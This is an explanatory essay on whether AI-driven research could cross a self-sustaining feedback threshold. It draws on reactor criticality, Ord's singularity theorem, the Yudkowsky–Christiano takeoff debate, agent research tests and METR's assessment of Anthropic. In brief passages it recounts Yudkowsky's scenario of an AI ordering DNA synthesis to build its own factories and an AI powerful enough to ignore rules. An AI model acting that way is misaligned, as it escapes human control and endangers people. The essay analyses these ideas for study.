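On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated research intern. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company means a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described this as "a legitimate AI researcher", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described it as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own.

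The two differ in who directs the work and in how long the tasks are. An intern's improvement can lead to another only after somebody decides what to do with it and sets the next task. People are therefore part of every generation, as well as an outside source of improvements. The process could still have a k above one, but no generation could be shorter than the time people need to make those decisions. People still put a good deal of effort into this step. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

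Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses the marker "no-human-involved AI R&D" in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), meaning an AI powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor without help. This marker measures independence, but an AI could independently build a successor that was only slightly better than itself, or that took years and a fortune to train.

### A test on unpublished research

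Scores on coding tasks are weak evidence of whether an AI can do the whole job of research, because somebody has already chosen the problem and the measure of success. For a more demanding test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

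An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for experiments, and access to the web. Each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. They gave the agent's persona paper two out of six and its other paper one, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

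The agents then gave up on those ideas too soon. In the persona run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other run, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, with well over 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called a "huge leap". Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

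Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same ways, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation for the failures.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These factors could have biased a close decision, but the papers do not seem to have been close to acceptance. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. Stronger models have also come out since.

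It is less clear that the threshold requires what the agents failed to do. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much progress at leading companies comes from work on open-ended questions and how much from raising well-defined scores. If most of it comes from raising scores, an AI could fail this test and still drive AI progress. Research judgement also involves several skills. The GovAI paper cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Choosing between written ideas may be much easier than noticing, two days into a project, that it needs a fresh start.

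### Many copies of a weaker researcher

A company that can run millions of copies of an AI might not need each one to be good at research. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of answering a research question well and 300 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Copies of one model are not independent, though. A model that always answers the same one question in a hundred and never answers the others also has a 1 percent success rate, but 300 copies of it do no better than one. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test abandoned promising ideas on both questions, and a model from a different company did something similar. This suggests that much of the failure is shared, although five runs, including two pilots, can't show how much. Running the copies at different settings or using several models would help somewhat.

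Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose that 1,000 copies each write a paper, ten of the papers are good, and a reviewer accepts 90 percent of the good papers and 5 percent of the bad ones. The reviewer then accepts nine good papers and about 50 bad ones, so only 15 percent of the accepted papers are good. If the reviewer accepted only one in a thousand of the bad papers, 90 percent would be good. More copies can therefore make up for weak judgement in producing ideas only if the reviewer's judgement is good enough to select among them. AlphaEvolve can use weak proposals because a computer program scores each one, but a new research direction has no such score.

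The AI reviewers in the test may be a start toward the missing ability. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, which agrees with the human verdicts, although one of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers deserved rejection, so the test doesn't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one. Kirgis and colleagues note that if they could, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts to train better AI researchers, and progress might be quick. The missing ability could then be closer than the rejected papers suggest.

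The GovAI paper concedes that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, the threshold would be higher, since a company couldn't reach it just by running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher. Growth beyond the threshold would also be faster, because each gain in ability would add more to research than the same gain in numbers.

For the same reason, working hours are a poor measure of research capacity. OpenAI has reported 3.1 days of agent work for each human working day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

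### Uneven abilities

An AI's abilities don't all improve together, so "human level" is not a single point. The agents in the test could do days of engineering without help but could not tell when a project had failed. Definitions of human level also compare AI with different people. OpenAI compares its AI intern with a skilled researcher, the GovAI paper uses top researchers, and Yudkowsky chose one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century.

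An AI can match a person's overall output without matching the person at each part of the job. Suppose that engineering takes 80 percent of a researcher's time and judgement takes the other 20 percent, and that an AI does the engineering a hundred times faster. If it needs five times as long as a person for the judgement, its total time is

0.8/100 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.008

or almost exactly the person's. If it needs only twice as long, it finishes the whole job about 2.5 times as fast. This works only if the AI reaches good decisions slowly. The agents in the test made poor decisions quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would have given them longer papers with the same faults.

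If the threshold requires expert ability in every part of the job, an AI crosses it only when its weakest ability reaches expert level. By then the AI would probably be far beyond human level at the rest, so the first "human-level" AI researcher would not have the same mix of abilities as a human one.

None of these arguments shows that k passes one exactly at human-level ability. Human ability still matters in practice, because people have to do or check any necessary task they are better at than AI, and a company can't double its number of expert researchers every few months. Once AI can do those tasks as well as people can, at a reasonable cost, the supply of researchers depends on chips and software instead.

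The table lists the main proposals in order of ability, from the narrow programmer to Good's machine. The last row is outside this order because it specifies no level of ability.

| Proposed threshold | Ability required | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow programmer (Yudkowsky) | Skill at programming, with little general intelligence | Natural selection produced human minds with no understanding at all |
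| Median estimate (Yudkowsky) | Much more than a better compiler, significantly less than a fast parallel von Neumann | The range is wide, and the true value is unlikely to be at either end |
| Crossover (Bostrom) | Contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else does | The system's own gains then mainly determine how fast it improves |
| End of the pre-criticality phase (Bostrom) | Better AI design than its programmers | Improving the AI also improves the best available designer |
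| Expert-level AI research (GovAI paper) | The whole research job at expert level, at about today's running costs | One company could run millions of copies, which would build better successors |
| No human involvement (Clark) | Building its own successor without help | People no longer have to take part in each generation |
| Fast parallel von Neumann (Yudkowsky) | A great mathematician's ability, with more speed and more copies than earlier designers | If this AI can't improve on itself, people can't improve on it either |
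| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Far surpassing everyone at every intellectual activity | Designing machines is one of those activities |
| Feedback condition (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) | None specified | Growth becomes explosive if feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas |

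## How fast would growth be past the threshold?

Two people could agree on where the threshold lies and still disagree by decades about how long growth would take after an AI crossed it. Talk of an "explosion" usually combines the claims that k passes one, that it ends up well above one, and that the generation time is short. For AI, the generation time is how long an improvement takes to help produce the next one.

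### Margin and generation time

Suppose k is 1.2. The number of improvements per generation has risen a thousandfold after n generations if 1.2ⁿ = 1,000, so

n = ln 1,000/ln 1.2 ≈ 38

If a generation lasts a day, the rise takes 38 days. If it lasts three months, the rise takes nine and a half years.

| k | Generations for a thousandfold rise | Time with one-day generations | Time with three-month generations |
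|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 349 | 349 days | 87 years |
| 1.2 | 38 | 38 days | 9.5 years |
| 2 | 10 | 10 days | 2.5 years |

A process with a k of 1.02 and one-day generations would grow a thousandfold in under a year, well before a process with a k of 2 and three-month generations would.

The generation time for AI is also very uncertain, because improvements can feed back in many ways. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for training a better model, to decades for replacing the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips.

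### Prompt and delayed improvements

Yudkowsky's "prompt critical" AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories. In this version of the analogy, better software corresponds to prompt neutrons, and more or better chips correspond to delayed neutrons.

Forethought describes three feedback loops, with delays that range from about three months for training a new model to years for building a chip factory. The delay in the chip technology loop is many months, because companies have to fit new technology into their factories and then print a stock of new chips. Delays also vary within a loop. Fine-tuning and other changes to a finished model take much less time than training a new one. Nvidia can often have a new chip design printed straight away, whereas ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, first has to build its improved machines and install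 them in factories.

An example shows how much the mixture matters. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.7 others after three months, through better software, and 0.5 others after two years, through better chips. The total k is 1.2. If the number of improvements grows at a steady rate g per year, there were fewer of them three months ago by a factor of e^(−0.25g), and fewer two years ago by a factor of e^(−2g). Today's improvements come from those two earlier groups, so

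0.7e^(−0.25g) + 0.5e^(−2g) = 1

The solution is g ≈ 0.20, so the number doubles every 3.4 years. If software instead accounted for 1.1 of the total k of 1.2, and chips for only 0.1, the number would double every 1.3 years, because software improvements could sustain the growth by themselves.

In a uranium reactor the two thresholds are only about 0.65 percent apart in k, because so few neutrons are delayed. In the first version of the example, chips account for 42 percent of the total, though nobody has measured the real share. If the share stayed at 42 percent, software could sustain growth alone only once the total k reached about 1.7. AI could therefore spend a long time between the thresholds, growing without limit but at the speed of the chip industry, whereas a small movement of a rod takes a reactor through that range.

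A reactor's prompt and delayed neutrons come from the same fissions, whereas AI might take over the three loops at different times. Forethought expects software to come first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip research would take longer to automate, since much of the knowledge is learned through apprenticeship and many tests need physical equipment. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots.

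Forethought describes three scenarios. In the "gradual" scenario, software and chip research are too weak to make progress accelerate, so growth begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after robots have been building chip factories for some time. In the "bumpy" scenario, software improves rapidly but slows after about a thousandfold gain, and the slower feedback loops drive growth later. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the chip loops before the software gains run out.

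The last scenario has no counterpart in a reactor, because neutrons cannot change the half-lives of the nuclei that emit delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky imagined an extreme version in which an AI that has used up the quick improvements works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to make molecular factories, which build faster processors. This would shrink a delay of years to days or weeks, but the AI would need to have gained the ability to carry out each step from software alone.

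Amdahl's law also limits how short the software generation can get. Suppose a company spends nine months on research for a new model and three months training it. If AI made the research a hundred times faster, the generation would still last just over three months. Experiments raise this minimum, because testing a new training method usually means training a model with it.

The company could avoid the wait by making only changes that need no training. Forethought points out that people could implement and test some of these in a day. From this, it argues that progress might conceivably become a hundred times as fast as in recent years, with effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) doubling every day or so. It also expects such changes to have diminishing returns, after which training time would again limit the speed of progress.

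Shorter generations may therefore come with a lower k. The Darwin Gödel Machine could try a new version of itself about every four hours because its language model stayed fixed, but its results suggested a k well below one. Similarly, an agent that repeatedly redesigns the software around its model has a very short loop, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves.

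### Ord's conditions for a singularity

In some economic models of AI research, capability rises towards a *vertical asymptote*, becoming infinite on a particular date called a *singularity*. Ord doubts that anybody working on these models expects this to happen literally. The models could still be useful if real progress followed the curve for a while before something stopped it. In his paper, he works out what would have to be true for progress to follow such a curve at all.

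The economic models reduce to an equation of the form

dA/dt = cA^m

where A is the capability or efficiency of the AI, and c and m are constants. If m is one, A grows exponentially. If m is two, the solution is

A(t) = A0/(1 − cA0t)

where A0 is the starting value, and A becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(cA0). The same happens at some date for every m above one, which corresponds to research returns, r, above one. In these models, then, any growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity.

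Ord shows that this result depends on using a power of A. He replaces A^m with a general function f(A). Each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A0 to infinity is

∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

There is a singularity only if this integral is finite. Take f(A) = A ln A, which rises faster than A itself, so growth is faster than exponential. The integral of 1/(A ln A) is ln(ln A), which has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. The solution is

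A(t) = A0^(e^t)

If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. A eventually outgrows every exponential, but it remains finite at every point in time.

An equation like this could describe real research. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from one another. But in a continuous equation, only a narrow range of functions gives growth of this kind. Raising the logarithm to any power above one, even 1.01, produces a singularity. Ord says he would have treated the whole class as a footnote if AI improved continuously.

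AI improves in steps, however, because somebody has to train a model or install a change before it can help with the next one. Let A_n be the AI's capability after n generations. Then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The values grow very quickly, but each one is finite. The continuous equation with the same f and starting value gives A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. By then, the stepped process has completed one generation and reached 2.

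A finite number of finite steps can never add up to infinity, no matter how fast the steps grow. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations within a finite time, so the length of a generation has to shrink toward zero, and quickly enough that the total time stays finite. If the first generation lasts a year and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, all of them together take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity.

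Ord combines these points in a theorem. If T_n is the length of the nth generation, a singularity occurs if and only if the sum of all the T_n is finite (which he calls the "Zeno condition") and A grows without bound over the generations (the "boundlessness condition"). The second condition is easy to meet. Adding the same amount to A in every generation is enough, and so is adding 1/n in the nth generation. But if generations shorten too slowly for the sum to be finite, no singularity occurs, however large the gains per generation.

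He illustrates the theorem with two processes. In the first, the nth generation lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, and there is no singularity. In the second, the nth generation lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, yet there is a singularity. The example also shows that whether a process has a singularity is a poor measure of how fast or dangerous it is. Suppose A starts at 1 and the first generation lasts a month in both. In the first process, A rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two months. In the second, A becomes infinite after about 101 months, but after 50 months it has grown by only about 69.

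Ord takes his example of a singularity driven by shorter generations from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, who proposed it in 1985. If AIs do the work of doubling computer speeds, each doubling makes them twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, computer speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, there are only five doublings in those four years, which make computers 32 times as fast. After that, speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year, and there is no singularity.

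Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time for AI, because each kind of improvement takes a certain amount of time. He suggests that capability could first grow exponentially at a human pace, while people do the research. As AI takes over, the generations shorten, and growth is faster than exponential. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a machine's pace, until capability approaches some ceiling. For instance, if each generation raised capability by 20 percent and generations shortened from a year to a month, growth would speed up from 20 percent a year to almost ninefold a year and then hold steady.

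### Where Ord departs from the economists

Economic models often track the *doubling time*, how long A takes to double, rather than the generation time. If A follows the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and every generation lasts three months, the average doubling time still shrinks towards zero, because each generation contains more doublings than the last. Someone who saw only the doubling time might predict a singularity that could not happen. If monthly growth were 10 percent, then 20, then 30, and the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than exponential, and its start looks like a hyperbola, but A never becomes infinite.

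In a growth model like Eth and Davidson's, with an r of 1.5 and a first doubling of one month, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than five months. If the gains came through new AI models that took three months to train, only one generation could be completed in that time. Improvements that need no new training could come faster, so the growth model may still be right about the first few doublings. It becomes unreliable once capability is supposed to double several times within a single generation.

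Ord's theorem also avoids part of the problem with measuring intelligence. Switching to a logarithmic scale can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether there is a singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can change whether there is one. For example, if an AI's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, its accuracy only reaches 100 percent on the tasks in question. A singularity in such a measure could really happen, and the AI might still be worse than people at many other tasks.

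The paper appeared in August 2026, and nobody seems to have published a detailed reply. Ord thanks Tom Davidson, who co-wrote several of the models he criticises, for helpful discussions. A defender of those models could reasonably answer that they were never meant to hold to infinity. A continuous equation is accurate while each generation adds only a few percent, and it can cover many doublings before the steps between generations matter. Ord largely grants this, so his argument is stronger against the shape of the curve near the end than against forecasts of a large, fast rise.

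He doesn't conclude that slower growth would be safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed never increased again, each year would still bring ten years of progress at the human pace. In an interview with podcast host Wiblin (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that he finds one credible. He thinks much depends on whether AI advances mainly through many small adjustments, which current models may be able to find, or through rare new ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce.

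### Does a threshold imply a jump?

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, a note for the research group AI Impacts, distinguished two events that people may confuse when they take the chain reaction as evidence that AI will change suddenly. One is the quick change in a single pile from almost inert to highly reactive. The other is the leap in the power of explosives, which made nuclear weapons a famous case of sudden technological change. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 five million times.

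Grace argued that the threshold in the pile explains very little of that leap. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, but chemical ones. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy, and there is nothing in between. Progress would have been abrupt even if weapons had not needed a critical mass and weaker nuclear bombs could have come first. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion, so even if weapons had improved steadily over that period, she calculated, each year would have seen about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. She saw no obvious equivalent in AI to the change from chemical to nuclear energy.

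The Chicago run supports her distinction. The pile crossed its threshold and produced only about half a watt. Each fission released as much energy as before, and the crossing changed only whether the number of fissions would keep growing.

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, debated whether crossing a threshold leads to a jump. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) had argued that people usually learn to make a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already change the world a great deal. He therefore expected world output to double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

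In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether gradual improvement in AI leads to gradual effects. Yudkowsky argued that it doesn't in simple models of self-improvement, and pointed to the "very huge gap in output behavior" between neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. He granted that an almost critical pile had existed before the critical one, but said it came only an hour earlier. He suggested that an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might likewise come only a month, or even an hour, before one that was great at it.

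Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, rather than when it was about as fast as they were. He argued that AI would at some point double the productivity of the whole research effort, even after accounting for every real bottleneck. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. People would see AI become steadily more useful before it became overwhelming.

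The two also disagreed about precedents. Yudkowsky cited the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke earlier trends in computer Go. Christiano thought Go had moved quickly because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI research before the critical period, leaving few neglected problems where one group could leap ahead. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would invest so much, because he thought regulation would keep early AI from transforming most industries. He expected world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules. Part of their dispute was therefore about governments and markets, and knowing the value of k would not settle that part.

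Both were right about different things in the mathematical part. Suppose people contribute one improvement per generation and k is 0.80, so the total has settled at five. Then k rises by 0.02 every generation. The middle column below shows the total when k reaches each value, and the last column shows what the total would be 100 generations later if k stayed at that value.

| k | Improvements in that generation | Improvements per generation, 100 generations later |
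|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 9.9 | 110 |
| 1.10 | 19 | about 400,000 |
| 1.20 | 47 | about 4.3 billion |

As k crosses 1, the total rises from 8.9 in the generation just before to 9.9 at k = 1 and 11.1 just after. Someone who watched only the output would see the smooth acceleration that Christiano described. But the long-run behaviour changes completely, as Yudkowsky said. The process settles at ten if k stays at 0.90, and keeps growing for as long as k stays at 1.10.

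How abrupt this would feel again depends on the generation time. The rise from 0.80 to 1.20 takes 20 generations, or 20 days if each lasts a day and five years if each lasts three months. Yudkowsky's comparison with an hour's notice in Chicago works only if AI's generation time is closer to a day, or if k rises very quickly.

A sudden rise in k is possible. Christiano thought a rapid takeoff very likely if people refused for some time to use AI in AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. That would be like pulling out a cadmium rod in one movement. Removing the last bottleneck in a research process could have a similar effect. Even if k jumped from 0.80 to 1.20, output would rise gradually, with totals in the example of 5, 7, 9.4 and 12.3. A leap within a few generations would take a much larger k.

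Gradual growth can also be fast. Christiano's intervals of six months, three months and so on add up to one year, so if they kept halving, his smooth curve would also end in a vertical line. By Ord's argument, they would stop halving when the generations could get no shorter. In his Hinton Lectures, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano said that capabilities would probably improve much faster within a year or two, as AI began to automate AI research. That forecast is compatible with his 2021 position, because he argued then that AI would noticeably speed up research before any takeoff, not that the takeoff was far away.

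## Could the crossing be seen coming, and had it happened by late 2026?

Reactor builders can predict when a pile will go critical while it is still subcritical, by measuring how strongly it amplifies a steady source of neutrons. AI researchers have no method as reliable, though several of their measurements partly serve the same purpose. The most thorough so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That doubling could come from a process well below the threshold or from one that had just crossed it.

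### Extrapolating to zero

Source multiplication, M = 1/(1 − k), rises so steeply near k = 1 that a graph of neutron counts gives little idea of where the count will run away. The inverse is much easier to read:

1/M = 1 − k

The builders count neutrons from the source alone, add some fuel, count again, and divide the first count by the second. This ratio reaches zero when k reaches one. After a few additions, they draw a line through the ratios and extend it to zero to find the amount of fuel that will make the pile critical.

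Suppose a counter reads 100 a minute with only the source present.

| Fuel rods | Counts a minute | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 2,000 | 0.05 |

The first ten rods only double the count, but a line through the first two points already reaches zero at 20 rods.

Real plots are rarely this straight. If the line steepens on the way down, extrapolating from the early points overestimates the fuel needed, and the pile goes critical sooner than expected. Reactor crews therefore commonly add no more than half of the predicted remaining fuel at a time. They also wait for the count to settle after each addition.

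Fermi's group used a version of this method while building the Chicago pile. Their foil counts were 119 a minute at 23 layers and 12,400 a minute at 54. A straight line through the inverses of those counts reaches zero at 54.3 layers, slightly before the true critical size of about 56 layers. The line reaches zero early because each layer added uranium, which also emitted the stray neutrons, so the count would have risen somewhat even without extra multiplication. Fermi corrected for this by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius by the count and plotting that instead. The group therefore knew in advance roughly which layer would make the pile critical.

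### Reading uplift as k

The nearest thing to M in AI research is *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the research compared with people working without it. In a toy model where AI amplifies people's work as a subcritical pile amplifies its source, uplift equals 1/(1 − k), so

k = 1 − 1/uplift

An uplift of two corresponds to a k of 0.5, and an uplift of ten corresponds to a k of 0.9. These values are only illustrative, because uplift alone can't determine k.

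Suppose a laboratory buys a compiler that doubles its researchers' output, but nothing they discover improves the compiler. The uplift is two, so the formula gives a k of 0.5, but the true k is zero. Uplift combines the share of the work that AI does with the effect of one improvement on the next, and k should include only the second. That effect may also change as the AI becomes more capable, so k could be rising at one laboratory and falling at another with the same uplift.

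The formula also lags when k is rising. In the previous section's example, people contributed one improvement and k rose by 0.02 each generation. The total had no time to settle, so the formula gives values that are too low.

| True k | Improvements in that generation | k according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 6.3 | 0.84 |
| 1.00 | 9.9 | 0.90 |
| 1.10 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 1.20 | 47 | 0.98 |

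The formula gives no value of one for any finite uplift, so anyone who relied on it would miss the crossing. In Chicago, Fermi avoided this problem by leaving the control rod still after each step and watching whether the intensity levelled off. The equivalent for AI would be to hold the number of researchers and chips constant for several generations and see whether progress still sped up. Leading AI companies are adding both as fast as they can, so none is likely to try this.

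An inverse plot can be drawn for AI, but it is hard to trust. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026. The inverses are 0.77 and 0.50, and a straight line through them reaches zero in early 2028. That line implies a factor of 4.3 in March 2027, but respondents expected 2.5. If the inverse kept falling at the rate implied by their forecast, it would reach zero in 2031.

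The survey answers may also be too high. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. This plot also has time on its horizontal axis, whereas Fermi plotted the number of layers, which he could stop adding.

### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Nobody can test for it by experiment, so they tried to calculate how close AI was to it. They roughly estimated that it would require each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by 15 percent, and that the actual figure was about 9 percent.

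The 15 percent comes from three quantities whose product must exceed 1. The first is research returns, r, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research input had both been growing about threefold a year. The second is the gain in capability from better software, about 6.5 index points for every 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. The third is the rise in research effort per index point, which nobody has measured well. With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

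To estimate the third quantity, they compared two Claude models 16 points apart on the index. Studies had not clearly shown any uplift when the earlier one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 percent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about four. Using that figure in the product gives a loop strength of about 0.6, below the threshold of one.

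Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker than 0.6. But the estimate averages over 16 points using only the two endpoints, so it could hide a recent change. If uplift had risen to twofold over the first 12 points and to fourfold over the last four, each of the last four would have raised productivity by 19 percent, which is above the critical threshold.

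The assumption that r is one is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research input may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If progress has not sped up to match, r is below one and the required gain is larger, at about 22 percent per point if r is 0.7. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

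### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). By Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from below 1 percent in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, described the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on Epoch AI's proposed scale. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and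 people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90 percent reached at least the level of collaboration.

In the toy model, AI's share of all improvements equals k, so 26 percent would suggest a k of 0.26. But the index counts tasks, and a task that Claude leads may produce an important improvement or none. Claude models also rated Claude's work, and they may share a bias that an outside rater might not have.

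The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. The figure counts only tasks that Claude leads, not those on which it collaborates. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in the spring, a modest improvement in the model could have added them to the count together.

In spring 2026 Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot. By November he had extended Anthropic's internal figures forward and found Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

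Such extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed curve. If the share was 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, a straight line reaches 90 percent around the end of 2027, while a standard S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in early 2027. Even a share of 100 percent wouldn't show that k exceeded one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR instead measured how fast the models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

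The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about two, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower, since it covers only well-specified tasks, the kind a test can score. Cunningham and colleagues think feedback could plausibly speed up such "narrow" abilities while broader ones, such as judging which research is worth doing, improve at the old pace.

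The factor also depends on the method used to analyse the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of treating the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

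Three unreleased models strengthen the case. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi points out that these models rule out a reading that was possible when the graph showed only released models, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. An outsider would therefore have noticed the change months late, if at all.

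The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and less in late 2025. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the toy formula, that gives a k of about 0.42. The true uplift is somewhat higher, because researchers were already using AI in the comparison period.

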